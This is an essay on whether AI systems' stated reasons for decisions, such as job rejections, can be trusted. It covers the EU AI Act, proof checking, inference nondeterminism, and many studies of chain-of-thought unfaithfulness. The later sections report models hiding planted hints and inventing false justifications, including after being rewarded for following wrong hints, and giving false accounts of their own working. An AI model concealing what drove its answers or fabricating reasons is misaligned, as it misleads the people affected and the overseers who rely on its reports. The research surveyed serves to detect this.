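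It isn't certain that anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in fields such as employment to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rule defining which systems are high-risk, so an employer could argue that there are no such systems to ask about until December 2027.

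## The case for reasoning that can be repeated and checked

Rudin and others want machines to reveal their actual reasons. Another view is that a decision's origin matters less than whether the reasoning offered for it holds up. If a model writes that it rejected an applicant because the job requires three years' experience and she has two, anyone can check the requirement and her experience without knowing what happened inside the model.

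Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone reaches a conclusion from what supports it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. A favourite example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dozing off and seeing a snake bite its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained their results, such as why replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms gives the same compound. Some historians doubt that Kekulé ever had the dream, but it was never evidence for the ring, so their doubts don't weaken the case for it.

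### Proofs that a computer can check

The distinction is clearest in mathematics, where a reader can check a proof step by step without knowing how its author thought of it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that had been open since the late 1970s.

Valiant's conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine many products, one for each way of picking an entry from every row without using any column twice. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion such products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the conjecture is that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

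According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps for an n-by-n table must grow at least as fast as

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

where c is some positive constant. A method counts as efficient if it needs at most about n^k steps for some fixed k, which is the same as 2^(k × log n) if the logarithm is to base 2. Because (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, no efficient method exists. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is still enough.

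Both companies also supplied their proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, but Lean requires every one. It accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the model reached the main idea by a lucky guess or after thousands of dead ends, or on whether any working it wrote accurately describes how it got there. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the Lean versions certify the results well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

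A proof can be valid without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years but found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

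People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch says the issue is that someone may code a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies something other than what was intended, not that Lean has bugs. Checking the theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is far shorter.

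The written proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean version, so Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

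Bastounis and his co-authors found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place the paper states a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves. They say the Lean code doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that it is wrong. Someone who wants a guarantee about the reasoning as well as the conclusion therefore has to make sure that the computer checked the same argument they are reading.

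### Justification before explanation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) apply a similar idea to decisions about people. Babic and Cohen still prefer readable models where these work. But such models are hard to build for text and images, so with Savulescu they now argue that people affected by an automated decision should have a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They distinguish "motivating" from "normative" reasons, which correspond roughly to actual and justifying reasons. A tool like LIME is meant to give motivating reasons but fails to do so, whereas a justification is only meant to give normative ones.

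Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust something without understanding it. Nobody fully understands how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding can also reduce trust. They imagine a simple, transparent program that ranks patients fairly for organ transplants, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood the program would trust it less. The example shows that transparency doesn't guarantee trust, but it also supports the case for transparency, because patients would learn about the sports car penalty only if they could see how the program worked.

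In Babic and colleagues' main example, a program ranks 100 people waiting for a kidney. The first 50 are white patients in their fifties and in poor health, and the last 50 are Black patients in their twenties and in good health. Tom, a Black patient, is ranked 57th and wants to know why. Justifying his rank would require weighing each patient's need, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long the patient would live afterwards, while following principles such as never counting race. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's rank.

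They consider one possible defence, that the program drew places at random and this pattern arose by chance. They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but probably not for kidneys. In either case, the defence works only if the program actually held a lottery. A justification that appeals to a fair process therefore depends on facts about how the program made the decision, and the proposal was meant to make those facts unnecessary.

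Muralidharan and Savulescu suggest that one model could recommend a decision and another could write an argument for it, whether or not the argument matches how the first model reached the recommendation. A person would then judge the argument. In their example, a model advises against chemotherapy for a man called Dave, partly because of his ethnicity. Knowing this would not help his doctor. She needs to know that chemotherapy would spoil Dave's enjoyment of food, which in his culture is a large part of what makes life worth living. She had overlooked this consideration, which happened to be correlated with his ethnicity.

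Muralidharan and Savulescu also think wrong decisions will tend to be detectable, because an argument for a wrong conclusion must contain a false claim or a mistake in reasoning. They admit that people may miss such errors and that a biased model could give respectable arguments for its decisions. For example, a bank's model might reject Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, because his score is below 720, but reject similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. To catch this kind of bias, they would regularly compare the justifications given to similar applicants.

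Such an audit works only if the stated standards are few and definite. If a job advertisement lists ten requirements, almost every applicant will fall short of at least one. A biased model could then reject one unwanted applicant for lack of experience and the next for weak references, without ever contradicting itself.

The two papers, both co-written by Savulescu, differ on who should do the justifying. Muralidharan and Savulescu would let a model draft the argument, while Babic and colleagues think people should do the moral reasoning themselves, at least for now.

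### How consistent people are

Comparing justifications works best if a decision-maker treats the same case the same way each time, but people often don't. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to set premiums for the same cases independently. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two premiums, as when one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700. Customers did not know how much their premium depended on which underwriter handled their file.

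People also disagree with themselves. In 2007 Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen reported an experiment in which seven experienced software professionals estimated how long various programming tasks would take. Each person estimated six of the tasks twice over three months, and their two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

An underwriter could probably have given a sensible reason for either premium, and a programmer for either estimate. Babic and colleagues take this variation as further support for their proposal, because organisations can reduce it but rarely eliminate it, so each judgement needs its own justification. But if an underwriter can give a sensible reason for either $9,500 or $16,700, hearing one gives little assurance that the premium is right.

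### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even though computers can repeat a calculation exactly and so ought to be more consistent than people. Much of this variation is deliberate. The program normally picks each token at random, favouring those the network gives a higher probability. Developers can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token, but the answer can still vary.

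The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100.4 again, which also rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. A language model does a vast number of such additions for every token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

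In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab concluded that changing load is the primary reason nearly all such services give varying answers (Willison, 2025). Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

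He and his colleagues released code that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls batch invariance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by the software company Morph, describes a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers without the new code and identical answers with it. According to Morph, the code reduces the model's speed by about a third. A later project, LLM-42, avoids some of that slowdown by enforcing exact repetition only for the requests that need it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a solvable engineering problem.

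The solution is not yet standard. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes models whose answers at temperature zero depend on whether they process a prompt alone or in a batch. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of chips and the batch size. To reproduce a rejection a year later, an employer would need to have kept the applicant's file and the same model, software and type of chip.

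*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making models deterministic, and variation in a model's answers can be informative. If a model rejects an applicant in 51 of 100 runs, the decision was close to a coin toss, which a single repeatable answer would hide. Determinism also guarantees the same answer only for exactly the same text. A model that always gives the same answer to one version of a CV may give a different answer when the applicant changes the layout.

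### Repeating a false reason

A system can be perfectly repeatable and still give a false reason every time. Suppose an employer has the file of an applicant with a foreign name and two years' experience, and submits three versions of it to four models, 100 times each per model. The first version is the original, the second changes only the name, to a local one, and the third keeps the original name but lists four years' experience. Whenever a model rejects the original, it gives too little experience as the reason. The table shows how often each model rejects each version.

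| Model | Original file | Local name | Four years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable and faithful | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Repeatable but unfaithful | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Faithful but not repeatable | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Neither | 60 | 0 | 60 |

An auditor who only resubmitted the original file could not tell the two repeatable models apart, because both reject the applicant every time and give the same reason, which passes a check of its logic. The auditor would have to change the name or the experience in the file to discover that one model bases its decision only on her name.

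The model that is faithful but not repeatable gives an accurate but incomplete explanation. Her experience did count against her, but the explanation leaves out the part luck played. If she had applied again with the same file, she would have had a 40% chance of getting through.

Repeatability makes false reasons easier to expose. If a repeatable model rejects a job applicant but accepts her when the employer changes only her name, the name must have made the difference, so one extra run is enough. If a model rejects the same application only 60 times in 100, a single acceptance under a new name could easily be chance, and the employer would need many runs to tell whether the name mattered.

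### Where there is no proof checker

The main weakness of this view is that no proof checker like Lean exists for most decisions that matter. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step, but employers, applicants and tribunals don't agree on whether three years is a reasonable requirement, whether part-time work should count towards it, or how far a strong interview makes up for a weak reference. A program can check whether a rejection follows from the employer's rule, but not whether the employer should have that rule.

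Babic and colleagues similarly say that we have no "moral microscope" for observing moral facts. They don't think a program could settle moral questions by finding out what most people believe, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it. A program may also be unable to settle disputed facts. If one former employer calls the applicant reliable and another calls her careless, the program can confirm that both letters are in the file, but it can't prove which is right.

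Reasons in such cases are also rarely conclusive. Once someone has proved a theorem, there can be no valid proof of the opposite. But there may be a sound case for hiring an applicant and another for rejecting her, and her name can then determine which one a model writes. Every step of its argument may hold up even though she lost the job because of her name. So the example of VP ≠ VNP doesn't carry over to hiring. We can ignore where a proof came from because it settles the question by itself, which an argument about an applicant usually doesn't do.

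An employer could bring hiring closer to mathematics by fixing exact rules in advance and applying them to every applicant, including those it hires. The stated reasoning would then produce the decision, and bias in the model could not affect which arguments are used. But the employer would be using a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends, and the language model would do little more than find the relevant facts in each file.

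### Reasons that come too late in court

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, rather than on reasons it thought of later. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, saying that it was following principles the courts had laid down about managers' duties. The Court found that those principles didn't go so far. The Commission also argued that its experience of reorganisations supported the decision, but the Court would not consider this because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it decided.

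The rule allows an agency to reach the same result again for a better reason. The Commission reconsidered the case, openly relied on its experience and refused the managers again. The Court upheld that refusal in 1947.

Babic and colleagues compare their proposal to the way appeal courts review trial judges. An appeal court asks whether the judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to find out what really moved her. The Court in *Chenery* accepted that an appeal court may uphold a correct ruling for a reason the lower court never gave. It treated agencies differently because Congress had entrusted certain judgements to them. An appeal court can work out a point of law for itself, much as anyone can check a proof, but a court that supplied a new policy reason for an agency would be making the agency's choice for it. Hiring is more like the agency's case, because someone has to use judgement,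 and an argument found afterwards doesn't show that anyone used it.

The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended a programme that gave protection from deportation to people brought to the United States illegally as children. Nine months later, while the decision was being challenged in court, a new secretary defended it with additional reasons. The Court disregarded the reasons that were not in the original explanation, and found that explanation inadequate. The department remained free to make a new decision.

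Under *Chenery*, courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, which may not be its real reasons. Courts seldom ask officials about their private motives, but they sometimes reject a stated reason as a pretence. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that the commerce secretary had decided to add the question long before the Justice Department requested it for that purpose, and that his own staff had prompted the request. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the matter back to the Commerce Department.

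*Chenery* doesn't apply to private employers, but lawmakers could adopt a similar rule for automated decisions. An employer would have to save the reason a model gave when it rejected an applicant, and could not replace it with a better one from LIME or another model after the applicant complained. This would prevent the employer from inventing reasons for a tribunal, but the saved reason could still be a rationalisation produced in the model's chain of thought when it made the decision.

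## Whether AI systems already invent their reasons

A record of a model's stated reason helps a rejected applicant only if the reason is true. Researchers have tested whether stated reasons are true by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it, by asking the same question in opposite forms, and by reading the network's internal activity. With each method, they have found models leaving out or misstating what decided an answer. Estimates of how often this happens range from almost never to most of the time, largely because the tests measure different things.

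### Planted hints

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that such cues had influenced, and only one mentioned the cue. Both models are long obsolete, but later researchers kept using the method.

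In 2025 Anthropic gave hints to two models that write long chains of thought, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and checked whether they mentioned them. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others put the answer in fake metadata, or told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and then gave the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%.

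This works like changing only the name on a job application. The question stays the same, so if the answer changes to match the hint, the hint was an actual reason. The score is easy to misread, so suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, then answers them again with a hint pointing to an option it didn't choose the first time. It keeps its answer on 54 questions, switches to the hinted option on 42, and switches to one of the other two options on 4. Those 4 switches, about two for each option, suggest that 2 of the 42 would have happened without the hint and that the hint caused the other 40. If the model mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, its score is 10/40, or 25%.

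This model switched its answer without mentioning the hint on 30 questions out of 100, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of its explanations are unfaithful. The test can't show whether its explanations were faithful on the 54 questions where it kept its answer. A model that switched only four times and mentioned the hint in one of those cases would also score 25%, though it would have left out the hint on just three questions.

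Chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a false argument for the wrong answer instead, whereas a hint test usually reveals only an omission. In Anthropic's example, a medical question comes with a hint that fish increases the risk of cancer, and the model writes a long argument against fish.

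Anthropic points out that quizzes containing hints are unlike real tasks. Its questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have made it easier to leave the hints out of their explanations.

### How the score depends on the test

Estimates of how often DeepSeek R1 describes a cue's influence on its answer vary widely. Anthropic found that it did so 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

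The choice of questions and hints may explain part of the gap, but so does the scoring method. Scorers have to decide whether a chain of thought that mentions the hint only in passing, or only as confirmation at the end, has acknowledged its influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A single percentage for a model therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the model.

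Comparisons within one study are more informative. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint as Anthropic. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of training predicted this rate better than model size did. Models were least likely to mention a hint when the conversation made it seem they had already given the hinted answer.

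Young also searched the text for words that referred to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young's conclusion that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it goes further than the evidence. A final answer is short and leaves out most of the working anyway, and a keyword search also counts passages that mention a hint to dismiss it. But the gap still matters to a job applicant, who will probably see only the final answer.

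Anthropic reported in 2025 that its newer models used planted hints so rarely that the test was no longer informative. That conclusion was premature, because when researchers repeated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, every one still followed wrong hints on some questions. Recent Claude models did so less often than those from early 2025, while the GPT-5.6 models did so fairly often and rarely mentioned it. For many of these models, however, the developers release only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out mentions of the hints that were in the original.

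### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does a vast number of calculations in parallel, and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the hint may still describe other things that affected the answer.

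The researchers first ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then checked those explanations in other ways. In one check, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on what it had written. In another, they altered the network so that it "unlearned" a single reasoning step, then looked for a change in the answer. For one of the models, at least half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

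They also separated a hint's direct effect on an answer from its indirect effect through what the model writes. In the following made-up example, the researchers combine different versions of the question and the working.

| Question | Working | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
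| Without the hint | Written with the hint in view | 45% |

The direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, and the effect through the working is 45 − 10 = 35 points. In the real experiment, when the hint came from a professor, the effect through the working was reliably above zero for every model and task, even though the working never mentioned the professor. The working therefore helped to produce the answer and wasn't just added after the answer was settled.

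This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the written reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it doesn't make the explanation adequate. The model is like the manager who thinks two years' experience is too little only because of the applicant's accent. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to disclose every critical factor, and neither the manager's nor the model's does.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They had models explain the same answer many times, and for one model the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the models leave out the hint mainly for lack of room. But if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

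1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

An applicant normally gets one explanation, which on these figures would leave out the deciding factor 87% of the time. Extra attempts also made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares. In the version published in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava conclude more cautiously that failing to mention the hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

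### Yes to both questions

All these tests insert something odd into the question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for invented reasons without inserting anything. They asked models, for example, whether one film came out later than another, and separately asked the same question with the films reversed. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, contradicts itself.

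Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes for the same reason, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

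The researchers collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model generally leaned towards yes or no on questions of that type, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
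| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

These rates are far lower than those from hint tests, but the two aren't comparable. A hint test counts only answers that the hint changed, whereas this test counts all pairs of questions, most of which give the model no reason to go wrong.

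An earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reported 5.3% for R1 and 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o. The rates fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions, where giving the same answer to both versions might be defensible. Royzman's team found a similar problem with the story of Julie and Mark. Students who seemed to have no reasons often did not accept the story's premise.

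Another explanation is that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film in the first version of the question and a different date in the second, it may be reasoning honestly from bad information. Arcuschin and colleagues can't rule this out for about half of the unfaithful pairs, in which the model changed its facts but not its style of argument. In 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, however, the model changed its argument but not its facts, as with the river and the salt flat. In one model, the researchers could also partly predict the lean towards yes or no from the network's activity before the model had written any reasoning.

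More thinking didn't always help. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, its rate of rationalisation rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. With the higher limit, it made up reasons for answering yes or no to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

They also found false claims about what the model had done in its working. One competition problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The text contained no such examination, although the final answer, n = 1, was correct. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a new conversation, it classified the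 step as invalid.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Comparing answers can show that a stated reason is wrong or incomplete, but not how the network reached its answer. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the network combined the two results to get 95.

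When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the training text must describe it many times, but presumably never describes the network's own method. The explanation is false about what the model did, but it does support the answer, because carrying the 1 gives 95. It also closely fits Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, since the model gave the explanation that anyone would have given, no matter who had done the sum.

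The same researchers found a more misleading case. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine, so it worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8. It then wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5, as if it had calculated the answer independently.

Both are single examples, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation. They show that this can happen, but not that it is common.

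### Settling on an answer before reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested more systematically whether models settle on an answer before they start to reason. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and recorded the network's activity just before the reasoning began. They then calculated

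w = (average activity before a yes) − (average activity before a no)

If the activity for a new question points in the direction of w, the model will probably answer yes. How far it points that way gives a score, measured before the model has written any reasoning. When a question the model went on to answer yes was paired with one it answered no, the yes question had the higher score more than 90% of the time on most tasks.

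Next they pushed the model towards the opposite answer by adding a multiple of w to the network's activity, or subtracting one, while the model wrote. In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When they pushed it towards the opposite answer, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Pushing equally hard in a random direction changed fewer answers, so general damage to the network doesn't fully explain the false reasoning.

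The experiment resembles the one in which Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often". In both, the researchers supplied the cause themselves, so they knew that the stated reason was invented. Both also relied on a cause that nobody meets in ordinary life, which is a weakness. Cox and colleagues kept pushing the model throughout its writing, which is a stronger influence than a settled first impression. Their models were also much smaller than those that companies sell, and the method rarely changed the answer of a model trained to reason.

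Settling on an answer early doesn't make a model's reasoning false. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether it is written before or after the conclusion. A teacher who sees the answer to a sum at once and then writes out the steps for a pupil may be describing how she got it.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues studied nine models. After each reasoning step, they estimated whether the network had already settled on the right answer and compared this with whether the text had stated it yet. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing after its answer had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps made almost no difference to the final answer.

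Li and colleagues call these steps "confabulated", but say the word describes only their timing. The word is still unfortunate, because a superfluous step can still be true. The study is good evidence that much of the written reasoning comes too late to affect the answer, but it doesn't show how much of that reasoning misstates the model's reasons.

An early answer can also bias the reasoning that follows. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how strongly three small models favoured an answer when they responded without reasoning. In the model they examined most closely, a strong initial preference led to shorter reasoning, with more argument for the preferred answer and less against the alternatives. This reasoning usually confirmed the preference. Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer's work for a client describes this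 quite well.

Telling a model to hide the answer doesn't stop it from rationalising. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model questions with their answers and had it write reasoning to connect them. When they told it not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but the answer had more influence on each word the model chose. They compare this to people trying not to think of something, who have to keep it in mind to avoid it. A reader checking for signs that the answer came first would therefore have found fewer of them, even though the reasoning depended more on the answer.

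### When the problem is hard

Models seem to depend more on their written reasoning when they can't solve the problem without it. Cox and colleagues' method for predicting answers worked worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. On those problems, the models were apparently still working out the answer as they wrote.

Emmons and colleagues applied this idea to hints in 2025, using Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot has since repeated the experiment with 11 recent models from several developers. A simple hint states the answer. A complex one might say that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the answer is C. Models often followed simple hints without saying so. They followed complex hints hardly more often than they would have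 picked the same wrong answer by chance, and when they did, they wrote out the calculation.

This is reassuring for anyone trying to catch a model carrying out a complicated plan, because the plan would probably have to appear in the text. But Dhoot notes that the models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or weren't inclined to, in which case the result doesn't show how honestly they would have reported using them. Dhoot also found that the models that followed simple hints most often weren't the ones that concealed it most, so an employer would need to measure hint-following and concealment separately.

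The result is less reassuring about hiring, because a model can react to a foreign name without writing out any reasoning, which makes the name more like a simple hint than a complex one. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues studied questions that call for common sense more than calculation, which are closer to judging an applicant. They found that models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning relied heavily on the reasoning they wrote. Other models, including some trained to reason, often used written reasoning only to support an answer they already had.

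The evidence on timing is mixed. Li and colleagues found that the point at which the network reached its answer tended to match the text less closely where written reasoning improved accuracy more. This needn't contradict the other results, since a model could depend on its early steps to find the answer and then write several more before stating it. But reasoning that helps a model may not accurately record when it reached its answer.

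### A swapped word

Researchers can also insert words into a model's reply and see whether it defends them, much as the Lund researchers did with photographs. In October 2025 Lindsey described such an experiment on several Claude models. Lindsey told a model to respond to a sentence with the first word that came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

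Lindsey then repeated the swap, but also inserted the model's internal pattern for "bread" into its activity from before the reply. The model now accepted the word as its own much more often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. It apparently checked the word against a trace of what it had been about to say, and inserting the pattern had falsified that trace.

In this respect the models did better than most people in the face experiment, who defended photographs they hadn't chosen. But an unrelated word is much easier to spot than a swapped photograph of a stranger. In a closer comparison, a model would choose between two similar job applicants, and researchers would then edit the conversation to show the opposite choice. The tests would still differ somewhat, because a person remembers looking at the faces, whereas a model may have little to go on except the edited text.

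### Comparison with people

Models and people make some of the same mistakes. Both leave out influences such as the position of the stockings or the pattern of right answers, and give respectable reasons instead. Their false explanations can be as fluent and detailed as their true ones. The results also depend heavily on the setting, so neither has a single rate of inventing reasons that we could compare.

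The evidence about models is better in one way, because researchers can rerun a model with one detail changed and find out what swayed a particular answer. The stocking study couldn't do this for any particular shopper.

The hint tests also differ from the stocking study in what the speaker could have reported. The shoppers had probably never thought about position, but a hint is in the model's prompt, and Young found that models often mention it in their chain of thought even when they leave it out of the final answer. In those cases, the closest human parallel may be the participants in Grassi's experiments who noticed the swapped picture and explained the choice anyway, rather than people who didn't know what had influenced them.

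The word "rationalisation" fits some of these cases better than others. It fits the steered models well, because the claim that Messi plays basketball supported an answer the researchers had imposed. It also fits the models that switched arguments to keep saying no. It may not fit a model that omits a hint, because the reasons the model does give may have helped produce its answer, as Zaman and Srivastava showed. "Incomplete" is a safer word for that model's explanation unless a further test shows that the stated reasons had no effect. The account of carrying the 1 is closer to confabulation, because it describes a method rather than defending a choice.

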